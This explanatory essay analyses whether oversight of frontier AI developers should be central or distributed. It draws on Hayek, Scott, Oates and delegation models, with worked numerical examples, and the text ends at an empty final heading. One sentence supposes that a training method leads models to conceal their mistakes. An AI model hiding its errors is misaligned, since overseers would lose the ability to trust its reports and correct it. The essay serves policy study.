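# Central or distributed oversight of frontier AI: what happens to local information

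## The argument that central overseers lose local knowledge

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They first train a model on a very large body of text and other data, using many specialised chips, then train it further on tasks and feedback until it follows instructions and can work unaided for stretches. During this process, staff test what the model can do and how it behaves. The company then decides whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Other businesses build the released model into their own products, so the same model may draft contracts in a law office and sort patients' messages in a clinic.

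Oversight of frontier AI companies means setting rules for them, testing their models, permitting or stopping training and release, and responding to incidents. A central overseer is a single body with final authority over a decision for a whole country, a bloc or the world. A long-standing objection from economics is that such a body would decide without knowledge that local actors hold. A local actor is anyone close to the facts a decision depends on, wherever they are, such as a developer's staff, a business that uses a model, a state or sector regulator, or a group of people whom the model affects. But knowledge that stays with local actors may never reach anybody who could act on it, either because nobody gathers it or because the people who have it would rather not share it.

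### Five decisions, and who is close to the facts

How much the objection weighs depends on what the overseer is deciding, and oversight of frontier AI involves at least five rather different decisions.

To set severe-risk limits, a society must decide how much danger of mass harm it will accept from frontier AI models, and which abilities, such as helping to make a pathogen, a developer may not release without strong protection. No single party has all the information these decisions require. Developers know their models, and weapons specialists and intelligence services know the threats, but the public's tolerance for risk is not a technical fact that any of them knows.

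A developer's own staff are clearly better placed than outsiders to test what a model can do and how it behaves. They can work with versions that lack the public safeguards, they hold the training records, and after months with a model they often have a sense of the settings in which it goes wrong. An outside tester's one advantage is the chance to compare models from several companies.

The decision to let a training run start or continue, or to let a finished model leave the company, depends largely on test results and on whether the safeguards work. The developer's engineers know the most about both, but their employer earns money if permission is granted.

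Responding to an incident involves stopping the system, warning others and tracing the cause. The information needed for this is usually split among several organisations. The organisation that suffers the harm may see the effects first, the developer holds the logs, and neither can tell whether a third company had the same problem last week.

The remaining task is setting rules for particular uses, such as what a model may do in a hospital, a bank or a classroom. Nurses, patients and health regulators know what tends to go wrong on a ward, while the developer mostly doesn't, even though it knows the model.

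### Lange's planning board and Hayek's reply

The objection goes back to a debate about socialism. Around 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a society with an extensive division of labour needs prices. Other economists had shown that a socialist state could get the prices it needed for its accounts by solving the system of simultaneous equations that describes equilibrium in its economy. Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins replied that no state could solve thousands of such equations in practice.

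The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way to avoid that problem in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). According to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set their prices. The board could start with an arbitrary list of prices, then repeatedly raise prices where demand exceeded supply and lower them where supply exceeded demand, so it would not have to calculate the right prices in advance. Lange later acknowledged that he had assumed this process would settle at the right prices.

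Economists usually read Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) as the answer to Lange's board, although it names Lange only once, half as a joke, and criticises Joseph Schumpeter most sharply. Hayek argues that nobody has all the relevant facts about people's preferences and the available means. These facts exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces in many different heads. If somebody did have them all, finding the best allocation would be a matter of logic, and Lange's board or a good mathematician could do it. Hayek therefore compares a single plan with the many separate plans that make up competition by asking which makes fuller use of what people already know. The answer depends on whether it is easier to bring everyone's knowledge to the centre or to send individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. He also mentions an intermediate option,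 planning by organised industries, and dismisses it as monopoly.

Hayek makes a concession that matters a good deal for AI, which is that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though someone still has to choose them. His case rests instead on knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. Examples are the knowledge of a shipper who fills half-empty tramp steamers, an estate agent who hears of a passing opportunity, and a foreman who knows of an idle machine. Almost everyone has some knowledge of this kind, but others can benefit from it only if the holder makes the decision or actively cooperates with whoever does.

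People who cite Hayek tend to omit that last alternative, which allows a central body to decide with help from people who have the local knowledge. A fair amount of the practical dispute over AI oversight is about whether those people would help.

Local knowledge is valuable because conditions change. If they did not, a board could gather the facts once and follow a fixed plan. Hayek thought economists underrated how much adjustment goes on because they looked at statistical totals, which move little. In his view, the totals are steady only because people all over the economy keep correcting for small surprises, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. A deeper problem is that an authority can produce statistics only by lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. Some knowledge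 therefore cannot reach the centre in statistical form, however diligent the officials are, and the planner must find a way to leave the decisions that depend on it to the "man on the spot".

Later writers have divided this knowledge into finer categories than Hayek did. Hard information is anything people can record, send and check, such as a test score, a log file or a count of blocked requests. Soft information loses its meaning or credibility when someone passes it on. For example, an engineer's remark that a model has seemed odd since the last update is much more informative to a colleague who knows her than to someone reading it in a quarterly report. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words, such as an experienced tester's knack for finding requests that get past a safeguard. These distinctions are useful because an overseer has to obtain each kind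 differently. It can demand hard information by law, and it can get some soft information by placing its own people close enough to judge the source. It can get tacit knowledge only by hiring people who have it.

Almost three decades after his proposal, Lange thought the computer had settled the matter. In an article published in 1967, after his death, he wrote that if he were to redo his essay, he would put the equations on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device of the pre-electronic age. He granted that some economies might be too complex for any machine. But faster calculation answers only the older objection about solving the equations, and does not address Hayek's 1945 objection about where the numbers in them come from.

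Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, reads the Soviet record in this light. Planners there could manage standardised operations, he argues, and faltered once the technology became uncertain, because they then had no benchmark against which to judge a factory's performance. One essay's reading of a whole economy's failure is not strong evidence, and plenty else was wrong with Soviet planning. Still, it is an awkward precedent for anyone who means to supervise companies at the edge of a technology, where good benchmarks are scarce. (The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have raised the possibility that AI will itself turn more local knowledge into something a centre can use.)

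### How states simplify what they govern

Hayek's planner lacks information and cannot get it. The political scientist James C. Scott studied how planners respond to this problem. They aim for what he calls legibility, which means arranging land, people and names so that an outsider can identify and count them. *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), which summarises his book *Seeing Like a State*, gives the example of a small road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. These names are clear to locals, but several other towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher would be confused. On state maps the road is Route 77. Scott acknowledges that the number leaves out information the local names contained, and that it may save the life of someone bleeding at the roadside.

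In his main case, which is less benign, officials in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony began to measure the crown's forests by a single figure, the yearly revenue from timber. The figure left out the fodder, thatch, medicines and bedding that villagers took from the forests, along with nearly all of the plants and animals. Foresters then replanted the forests to fit the figure, with one species, all of one age, in straight rows. For nearly a century yields were steady and costs low. Then the soil was depleted, and the uniform forests proved far more vulnerable to disease and storms. The delay ought to worry a regulator, because for decades an official who judged the policy by its own numbers would have found nothing wrong with it.

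Measurement also changes the thing measured. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, a sensible proxy for size that an assessor could check from the street. Peasants responded by building with as few openings as they could, and Scott reports that this harmed their health for more than a century. An AI regulator runs a similar risk whenever it picks a convenient proxy for danger, such as the computing power used in training or the score on a fixed test, because developers can fit their models to the proxy.

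DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, treats Scott's book as the final stage of the Austrian economists' long fight against central planning. Levy (2010), in *Letters Department*, distinguishes Scott from Hayek because Scott's planners reshape society, sometimes breaking it, to make it easier to know, and quite often learn much of what they need for their purposes. On Hayek's account, a central overseer of AI would stay ignorant of what developers and users know, whereas on Levy's reading of Scott it might do rather well by making every developer use the same test suites, incident categories and documents. Problems would then appear later in whatever these standard forms did not record.

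Being hidden from the state does not always benefit people. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), J. Bradford DeLong returned to Scott's argument with the example of Flavius Apion, a late Roman landlord whose armed retainers beat tenants who displeased him. The emperor Justinian disliked such private forces but could do little about them, partly because Apion also headed his bureaucracy. Some of Scott's own evidence supports the same point. He notes that local elites actively kept their communities opaque to the state as a form of resistance, and that an outsider who depends on a "local tracker" to find his way is liable to be manipulated. Much the same risk applies to an overseer that can understand a frontier model only through the company that built it, because the company has interests of its own.

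Scott thinks large firms simplify at least as ruthlessly as states, except that a firm's simplifications have to be profitable. A developer that writes one usage policy for all its customers is also far removed from the ward or the classroom.

### What one rule for everyone costs

When officials lump cases together, the knowledge they lose is mostly distributional. It is knowledge of how risks, needs and costs vary across cases, and of which case is which, rather than knowledge of the average.

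Suppose three organisations use the same model. One runs a writing aid for adults and needs safeguards at level 2, on a scale where higher means stricter. A bank's customer service needs level 5, and a counselling line for people in crisis needs level 11. Suppose also that the harm of a wrong setting is the square of the gap between the level an organisation gets and the level it needs, so large errors count for much more than small ones. An overseer that must choose one level for all three minimises the average harm by choosing the mean, which is 6. The gaps are then 4, 1 and 5, their squares are 16, 1 and 25, and the average harm is 14.

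That 14 is the variance of the three needs, and this is no accident. For any uniform level r,

average squared error = variance of needs + (r − mean need)²

Choosing r well eliminates the second term but does not change the first, which is the loss from treating different users alike. An overseer that already has the average need right therefore gains nothing from better research into it.

Learning how the needs are spread would let the overseer calculate how much it is losing, but not reduce the loss. Suppose it discovers that one user needs 2, one needs 5 and one needs 11, but not which. If it assigns those three levels at random, the expected average squared error is 28, twice as high as before, because it will now sometimes give the crisis line level 2. Its best option is still to give everybody 6.

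However, even partial knowledge of which case is which can greatly reduce the loss. Suppose the overseer can recognise the crisis line, perhaps because such services hold a licence, but cannot tell the other two apart. It sets 11 for the crisis line and 3.5 for the others, and the error falls from 14 to 1.5. One piece of hard information has removed nearly nine-tenths of the loss without anyone on the spot making the decision. How much a central overseer loses thus depends on whether the differences that matter correspond to something it can observe and check.

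Under the squared gap, a setting that is too strict is as bad as one that is too lax by the same amount, which is often wrong for safety. If a shortfall is ten times as bad as an equal excess, the best uniform level rises from 6 to 9.75. Most of the remaining loss then comes from the writing aid and the bank, which are restricted more than they need to be.

### Oates's theorem and the premise it leans on

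The public finance economist Wallace Oates drew a general conclusion about government from this sort of reasoning. His decentralisation theorem of 1972 concerns a public service that people consume within separate districts and that costs the same to supply locally or centrally. If each local government provides the efficient level for its own district, the result is at least as good as any single level that the central government could provide everywhere. In the example, local choice scores 0 and the centre scores 14.

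The centre loses in Oates's theorem because it is assumed to set the same number everywhere. A centre that could set 2, 5 and 11 would do as well as the localities, and critics have complained that Oates settled the matter by definition. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, grants that a fully informed central government with wide powers could conceivably vary its services from place to place, but he thinks this unlikely for two reasons. A central agency finds it hard to learn what people in each place want and what the efficient level there would be. Even if it knew, political pressure for equal treatment would make it hard to give some places more than others.

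Of these reasons, missing information is the one that turns the theorem's assumption of uniformity into a result. An overseer that cannot tell the three users apart will choose 6 for all of them, even if nobody forces it to, because every other choice open to it does worse on average. Each time the overseer finds a difference it can verify, the assumption weakens, and so does the case for delegating the decision. Someone who cites Oates against central AI oversight therefore needs to explain which differences between cases the centre could not find out. The political reason does not depend on missing information. A regulator that puts stricter conditions on one developer than on its rival can expect a complaint, probably a lawsuit, and it may fall back on a common rule even though it knows that different conditions would be better.

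To favour decentralisation outright, the theorem also requires that local decisions have no spillovers, meaning costs or benefits that fall on outsiders. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes Oates's approach as a balance between two kinds of waste: a central government supplies the same level of public services to places that want different levels, while local governments ignore spillovers. The paper contrasts this with 2003 work by Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate, which studies bargaining among legislators and attributes the waste of central government to an unequal division of spending. On that view, a central authority that is free to treat cases differently may favour whoever bargains best, which is a reason for caution about simply giving an AI overseer more discretion.

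Oates recommends placing each service at the lowest level of government whose territory includes its benefits and costs. He stresses that this is only a guideline, and he applies it to regulatory powers as well as spending. For AI, it gives different answers for different decisions. If a clinic's model sorts messages badly, the harm falls on that clinic's patients, and a health regulator covers that territory. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, the affected territory is the whole world. Protection against that is closer to what Oates calls a national public good, something everyone consumes together, so it makes little sense to ask how much of it each district would prefer.

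A related worry is that local regulators would relax their standards to attract companies. Oates was sceptical of such races to the bottom. He reports that when the Reagan administration handed some environmental responsibilities to the American states in the 1980s, none of the handful of studies found less spending on pollution control or worse environmental quality. These findings weaken the case for assuming that state-level AI rules will collapse under competition. They apply less well to frontier developers, because there are few of them, their models reach users everywhere at once, and their worst accidents would mostly harm people outside the state that regulates them.

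### From allocating goods to regulating risk

Hayek thought that leaving decisions to the man on the spot was not enough, because that man knows little beyond his own surroundings and still has to fit his choices into everyone else's. In his account, the price system solves this problem. If a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and people who use tin begin to use less. Makers of substitutes do more business, and the effect spreads to the substitutes of those substitutes. Hardly anyone involved knows what started these changes or needs to, because the price carries the information each person requires.

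Oversight has no such price signal. If testers at one company find that a new training method makes models conceal mistakes, other companies learn of it only if someone writes up the finding and sends it, and someone reads it. Tin users can respond to a higher price without knowing why it rose, but these companies cannot tell whether the problem applies to their own models until they know what caused it.

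Prices also give people a reason to act on the information. A manufacturer who ignores the price of tin loses his own money, but when a developer ignores a danger, most of the harm may fall on strangers. The developer can therefore have excellent local knowledge and still make choices that are bad for everyone else. Legal liability and insurance premiums partly correct this. But insurers set premiums from records of past losses, which hardly exist for the most severe harms, and no company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

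Lange's board and Hayek's traders both reach good prices by noticing and correcting errors. This is tolerable when an error means a warehouse of unsold screws or a mistake by a customer service model. It is a poor method for setting limits on severe risks, because the first error might cause the harm the limit was meant to prevent.

Roughly half of Hayek's economic argument carries over to AI oversight. He gives good grounds for thinking that a central overseer will lack knowledge it needs, but none for thinking that separate decisions about AI risk will fit together if the overseer does not intervene, because they lack the prices that coordinate decisions in his account. Something has to replace prices, and the obvious candidate is pooling reports from many sources to reveal patterns. One body can collect incident reports from everyone and leave the decisions about how to act on them to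 others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom devoted much of her work to systems in which several overlapping authorities divide such tasks.

In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, the economist Daron Acemoglu observes that for decades people used Hayek's argument to reject regulation of all kinds, including rules on the release of new products. He agrees with Hayek that decentralisation is desirable, and considers two ways AI might undermine the argument. The first is that AI could gather and process enough data to make central planning work. Acemoglu finds this superficial because Hayek was concerned with adaptation to change, which requires people to create information as well as use it. A language model cannot collect information that nobody has yet discovered. This matters for release decisions, because an overseer that keeps a model off the market also prevents people from discovering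 its good and bad effects in use. That loss has to be weighed against the harm that accidental discovery can cause.

Acemoglu also argues that planners can misuse the information they have. He writes that Stalin had enough information to avert the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, but used it to extract as much grain as possible. A central AI authority might likewise know all it needed and still serve the wrong ends. People who oppose such an authority often conflate this complaint with the complaint that it would lack information, but better reporting would address only the lack of information.

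In his essay's second challenge, Acemoglu doubts that a market led by a few large firms would still make decentralised use of information, since those firms are themselves in the business of centralising it. He was describing the market of 2023, led by Google and Microsoft. More developers compete now, but his point still holds because so many people get their answers from a handful of models. He concludes that keeping knowledge and decisions dispersed may require regulation, whereas Hayek is usually cited against it. This also means that weakening a central overseer may move decisions to the developer's head office rather than closer to the clinic or the school.

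The knowledge argument is therefore much stronger for some of the five oversight decisions than for others. It is strongest for rules on particular uses, where needs vary from case to case, much of the relevant knowledge is soft or tacit, and most of the harm stays near the user who caused it. It is weakest for severe-risk limits, where the relevant knowledge is largely the scientific kind that Hayek was ready to leave to experts, and the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

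Incident response has a local part and a central part. Whoever can reach a misbehaving system first should shut it down, and Hayek's point about rapid change fully applies here. Working out whether the same failure is happening elsewhere takes someone with reports from many places. Testing also has both parts, since the developer's staff know their own model from experience but only an outsider can compare it with others.

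Permission to train or release is the hardest of the five to place. The developer knows far more than anyone else about whether its model is ready, which on Hayek's argument is a reason to let it decide. But the developer also stands to gain the most from approval. Hayek could rely on prices to roughly align private gain with the public interest, so he did not need to say how much a decision-maker's knowledge is worth when the two conflict.

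## Formal models of when to hand over a decision

Hayek noted that a central body can use local knowledge if the people who hold it cooperate, but he did not ask when they would. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up that question in work published in the early 1970s. He pointed out that people who know how an authority will use their reports can choose what to report. For example, a factory manager who expects a higher quota if he admits to spare capacity will tend to keep quiet about it. Hurwicz called a scheme incentive-compatible if each participant does best by following its rules, and he wanted economists to judge schemes for running an economy by this standard as well as by how much information they need.

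A frontier developer is in much the same position as the factory manager when an overseer asks how dangerous its new model is. The overseer can decide without asking, ask and then decide, or let the developer decide, perhaps within limits. Economists have modeled this choice, mostly in firms. Under some simplifying assumptions, their models show how large a conflict of interest has to be before local knowledge stops being a good reason to delegate.

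### What a biased expert reports

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an expert who knows a fact and a decision-maker who does not. The expert sends a report at no cost, and the decision-maker cannot check it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk. The decision-maker understands the expert's motives and takes them into account.

Suppose the fact is how widely the developer can safely release a new model, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (to everyone, without restrictions). Before hearing from the developer, the overseer considers every value equally likely. The overseer wants the release to match the safe level. The developer earns more from a wider release, so it wants to exceed the safe level by 0.1. This gap is the developer's bias, written b.

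The developer cannot credibly report the exact safe level. If the overseer believed the report, the developer would add 0.1 to the truth. An overseer who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would add 0.2, and so on. But a vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the developer reports only whether the safe level is below or above 0.3, and the overseer responds with the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. If the safe level is exactly 0.3, the developer would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 0.15 if the safe level is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, so it never gains by lying.

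Sobel and Crawford prove that equilibrium reports always take this form, in which the expert in effect reveals only the interval that contains the fact. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. The closer the two parties' preferences are, the more informative the reports can be. With a bias of 0.05 the developer can distinguish three intervals, and with 0.1 only two. At 0.25 or above, its reports contain nothing the overseer can use. The intervals also differ in width. In the example, the upper one is more than twice as wide as the lower one, so the overseer learns less about the models for which the developer makes the higher claim.

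### Losing information or losing control

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares asking an expert for information with letting the expert decide. An overseer that keeps the decision loses information, because the developer makes its reports vague. If the overseer delegates the decision, it loses control, because the developer uses everything it knows but for its own ends. Dessein finds that delegation is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the overseer's uncertainty.

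The standard version of the model makes this precise. The fact is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it wants. An overseer that decides without information picks 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. A developer that is free to decide always overshoots by b, so full delegation costs the overseer b². Asking first costs

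1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

where N is the number of intervals the developer can distinguish, which is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The table gives the overseer's average loss for several values of b, along with the loss from letting the developer decide below a ceiling.

| Bias b | Decide without asking | Ask, then decide | Delegate fully | Delegate below a ceiling | Best ceiling |
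|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.5 |

At a bias of 0.1, the overseer's loss from delegating is about a third of its loss from asking. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) restates Dessein's general result for this case, which is that full delegation beats asking whenever the developer's reports would be informative at all. The formula confirms this. With two intervals, the loss from asking is b² + 1/48, compared with b² from delegating, and with three or more, the formula's second term alone is greater than b². Even when reports are worthless, the overseer should delegate until b² reaches 1/12, at a bias of about 0.29, which is the standard deviation of the fact the overseer does not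 know. At a bias of 0.3, the overseer does slightly better by going with its own guess.

The same comparison applies to the three organisations that needed safeguards at levels 2, 5 and 11, where the best uniform rule caused an average harm of 14. If each organisation chose its own level but set it two levels too lax, the average harm would be 4. Local choice would remain better until the organisations' bias reached about 3.7 levels, the square root of 14. Oates's theorem covers only the case of no bias. Hayek's argument can therefore hold despite Hurwicz's objection, since a biased person on the spot may do better than an impartial official who cannot tell the cases apart, provided the cases differ by more than the bias.

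The result is different when the decision is a plain yes or no. *Accept or Reject* models an agent who advises on whether to approve a project, and finds that a principal with no information of its own gets the same outcome whether it asks for advice or delegates the decision. The agent recommends all the good projects and some bad ones, but few enough bad ones that the principal still does best by approving. The share of bad projects that get through grows with the agent's bias. Permission to train or release a model is often close to a yes-or-no decision. On this account, a licensing body without its own testers would approve much the same models the developer would have released without it.

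### A ceiling set from above

The overseer can do better than either asking the developer or delegating outright. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, looked for the best rule an overseer could commit to, including rules that use lotteries. In the standard case, that rule lets the developer choose any level up to a ceiling of 1 − b and gives it the ceiling if it wants more.

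The average loss under this rule has two parts. If the safe level is below 1 − 2b, the developer releases as widely as it wants, which is too wide by b, and this adds b²(1 − 2b). If the safe level is higher, the ceiling binds, and the release is too wide for some models and too narrow for others, by at most b in either direction. This adds 2b³/3, for a total of b² − 4b³/3.

In AI policy, the ceiling is a safety limit that a central body sets in advance, and the developer can choose freely below it. To set the limit, the central body needs to know the range of possible risks and roughly how biased the developer is, but not anything about the particular model. The limit should be stricter for a more biased developer, so it falls from 0.9 at a bias of 0.1 to 0.7 at a bias of 0.3. It also constrains the more biased developer more often, in three-fifths of cases compared with one-fifth.

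A ceiling is especially valuable when the bias is in the middle of its range. At a bias of 0.3, full delegation is worse than deciding blind, but delegation below a ceiling has an expected loss about a third lower than deciding blind. At a bias of 0.5, the ceiling equals the overseer's own best guess and the developer always chooses it, so the developer's knowledge no longer affects the outcome. For any larger bias, the best rule is still a fixed level of 0.5.

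The overseer must leave the developer alone below the ceiling, which is difficult. If a developer with a bias of 0.1 chooses 0.3, the overseer can infer that the safe level is 0.2 and will want to correct the choice. Once it does, other developers will expect to be corrected, and their choices will stop revealing what they know. The overseer therefore has to tolerate an excess it can see, which a public agency would find hard to explain after an accident.

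Kolotilin and colleagues consider an overseer that cannot make such a promise but can rule out some of its own options beforehand. In their example of university tenure, the university could respond to a department's recommendation in many ways, such as a pay rise without tenure, but it limits itself to promotion or dismissal. In the standard case with a bias of 0.3, a regulator could limit itself to two permits, for release at 0.34 and 0.66. The developer would then recommend the narrower permit if the safe level is below 0.2 and the wider one if it is above. The regulator would have no reason to overrule either recommendation, and its average loss would be 0.058. That is close to the 0.054 it could get with a ceiling, even though it keeps the final say. Without the restriction, it would have learned nothing. Adding more permits can make matters worse, because a regulator with two similar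 options will be tempted to switch between them after hearing the developer's recommendation.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent who expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever will pass, so the proposals become less informative. This counts against giving a central body a veto over ordinary product decisions, but much less against a veto over models that could cause mass deaths, where the conflict may well be extreme.

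### Spillovers and the size of the bias

In these models b is just a number. For AI oversight, its main source is probably spillovers.

Suppose that each extra unit of release harms outsiders by 0.3, none of which the developer bears, and that the developer's marginal gain from widening the release falls by one with each unit of width. The developer widens the release until its marginal gain is zero. The overseer would stop 0.3 units earlier, where the marginal gain is still 0.3 and just offsets the harm to outsiders. The bias is therefore equal to the harm per unit that the developer does not bear.

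If liability law makes the developer pay half of this harm, the bias falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and the loss from full delegation falls from 0.090 to 0.0225. Better liability rules therefore make it safer to leave decisions with the people who have the information, unless the harm could exceed what the developer can pay.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes the same pattern inside companies. Headquarters traditionally keeps decisions that affect other divisions, such as advertising and bargaining with unions, and leaves manufacturing and purchasing to each division. On this pattern, rules for a clinic's use of a model would be set locally, and limits on help with pathogens would be set centrally. The bias can also make a state regulator too strict with a model, if its own residents bear the risks and people elsewhere get the benefits.

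### When one kind of error is catastrophic

In the standard case, an overseer should keep less control as large errors become more harmful. Full delegation always produces the same moderate error, b, whereas an overseer deciding blind is sometimes wrong by as much as 0.5. If losses grow with the fourth power of the error, full delegation beats deciding blind up to a bias of about 0.33 instead of 0.29. Kolotilin and colleagues make a similar point about risk aversion: a less risk-averse overseer worries less about missing information and more about losing control. In a working-paper version of his article, Dessein (2000) also lists risk aversion among the things that affect the gains from delegation.

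However, this result assumes that releasing a model too narrowly is as bad as releasing it too widely by the same amount. This is clearly wrong for a model that could help someone kill many people, and the developer is biased towards releasing too widely, which is the worse error.

Suppose instead that an excess is ten times as bad as an equal shortfall. The average loss from full delegation is then 10b². An overseer that has to choose one level blind chooses about 0.24 instead of 0.5. Its average loss is 0.19, which is lower than the loss from full delegation once the bias exceeds about 0.14. The best ceiling also falls, to 1 − b√10. With a bias of 0.1, that is 0.68, compared with 0.9 when the two errors are equally bad. If an excess is a hundred times as bad, a developer with a bias of 0.1 should get no discretion. The best ceiling is then about 0.09, and the developer will always choose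 that level, however much it knows about its model.

This is the strongest reason in the formal models for setting severe-risk limits centrally, and it applies even if the central body is not well informed. The drawback is that a limit of 0.09, as in the example, holds back many AI models that would have been safe at a much wider release.

Aghion and Tirole describe another arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the agent can act without approval and the principal may stop the activity later at some expense. A company could deploy a customer service model on these terms, since a regulator can have it switched off when complaints come in. The arrangement makes much less sense when stopping does not undo the harm, as when a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and anyone can keep a copy.

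### Reports an overseer can check

The comparison between asking and delegating looks quite different if the overseer can verify what it hears. Much of what a developer knows is hard information, meaning that it can be checked.

Suppose the developer can prove the safe level of its model whenever it wants to. If the overseer treats silence as a bad sign, developers with the safest models will prove their safe level. Silence then looks worse, so developers with slightly less safe models will do the same, and this continues until only those with the most dangerous models have nothing to gain from disclosure. The overseer therefore learns the safe level in every case and can set the release to match it, which reduces its loss to zero. No delegation rule does as well when the developer has any bias.

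Aghion and Tirole mention a simpler use of the same idea. If one of the agent's possible projects would be disastrous and the agent can supply hard evidence, a principal who knows nothing about the projects can refuse to approve any of them until the agent has ruled the disaster out, then let the agent choose among the rest. An AI overseer could likewise require a developer to show that a model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon, and otherwise leave the decision to release it to the developer. The overseer would need to be able to judge the evidence, but would not need to know the model as well as the developer does.

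Outside evaluators are much more useful when they produce evidence than when they only pass it on. Goltsman and colleagues model a neutral mediator who hears the expert's report and makes a recommendation that the decision-maker is free to ignore. A mediator who only relays or censors the report is useless, since the expert could have done either alone. The mediator helps only by adding random noise, which weakens the link between the report and the decision and so makes the expert more willing to reveal information. Even the best mediator leaves an average loss of b(1 − b)/3, or 0.07 at a bias of 0.3. A neutral evaluator without access to the AI model is therefore worth little, while one that runs its own tests on the model is in a much stronger position because its findings do not depend on the developer's candor.

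A weakness of the argument from silence is that a developer may have no results to hide because it never ran a test. The overseer cannot always tell whether a developer is concealing results or has none, and a company that expects bad results to delay its product has some reason not to run the test.

### Who bothers to find out

Aghion and Tirole mainly study how authority affects the effort people put into acquiring information. In their model, a principal and an agent each work to learn which of several projects is best, and either may fail. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. A principal with formal authority loses real authority if she is uninformed, because she can then do no better than approve the agent's proposal. An overloaded principal approves many projects she would have rejected if she had had time to look into them.

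A principal who is well informed can overrule the agent, but the agent then has less reason to do the work. Suppose an overseer independently identifies the best way to make a model safe half of the time. The developer's staff might find their own preferred solution 60% of the time if the decision is theirs, but only 40% if the overseer can overrule them. Let the overseer's preferred solution be worth 1 to it. If the staff's solution is worth 0.9 to the overseer, the overseer can expect 0.74 from delegating and 0.68 from keeping control. If the staff's solution is worth only 0.5, delegating yields 0.50 and keeping control yields 0.60. The extra effort makes up for the loss of control only when the two parties want fairly similar things. (These figures hold the overseer's own effort fixed. In the full model, it makes less effort when it has delegated.)

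Whether scrutiny makes developers less careful depends on the kind of work. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which everyone knows in advance what the wrong action is, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In those models, more inspection produces better behaviour. A rule that requires a developer to secure its AI models against theft is of this type. Scrutiny can reduce effort in open-ended work, especially the search for failures that nobody has thought to list. If a central body can overrule a company's safety team about what to investigate, the team may stop looking for anything the central body has not asked about.

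Authority also affects voluntary reporting. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent who has the right to decide always benefits from telling the principal what he knows, because it might help her find something useful when he can't, and she can't use it to overrule him. A subordinate risks being overruled by a better-informed superior, so he shares information only if their interests are sufficiently aligned. If an overseer gains the power to stop training runs, developers might therefore stop volunteering their early suspicions. The overseer can compensate by demanding hard, verifiable information, but this usually excludes early suspicions.

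Elena Carletti, Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez apply this kind of reasoning to public regulators in *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union*. In their model, a central agency makes all the decisions about banks but relies on national supervisors to gather information. If the two have different objectives, the national supervisors have less reason to gather it, because the central agency may use it to take steps they would not have taken. Banks may then take more risks than they would under independent national supervisors. But a tougher central agency also raises standards, which discourages risk-taking. The theory does not settle which effect is larger, so economists have looked for the answer in data on bank supervision.

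An international AI authority that relied on national institutes to test models would face much the same problem. It could avoid this by employing its own testers, but that would be expensive, and the testers would have to develop for themselves whatever tacit knowledge the institutes already had.

### Decisions that have to fit together

One reason to centralise is coordination, since two hospital regulators could impose incompatible requirements on the same model. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) shows that decentralisation can still work better, even when coordination is extremely important. It models a company whose division managers each know their own local conditions and must adapt to them while keeping their decisions consistent with each other's. As coordination becomes more important, the managers communicate better with one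 another, because a clash would hurt them all. Their reports to headquarters get worse, because each wants to pull the common decision towards the conditions in their own division. The result depends on the managers themselves suffering from a lack of coordination, so it offers little reassurance about rival developers whose failure to coordinate mostly harms other people.

Other models divide authority according to what each party knows and controls. Deimen (2023) finds that the better-informed of two divisions may be the one that should decide, even if it has less at stake. In *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso 2009), a principal gives up control over one activity to get more honest reports about another. This works if the activities are complementary, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. For instance, monitoring users is worth more when a release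 is wide, so an overseer that lets the developer design the monitoring might get better information about how wide the release should be. If the activities are substitutes, as filtering requests and vetting customers may be, giving up control over one makes the reports about the other worse.

### If AI makes local knowledge portable

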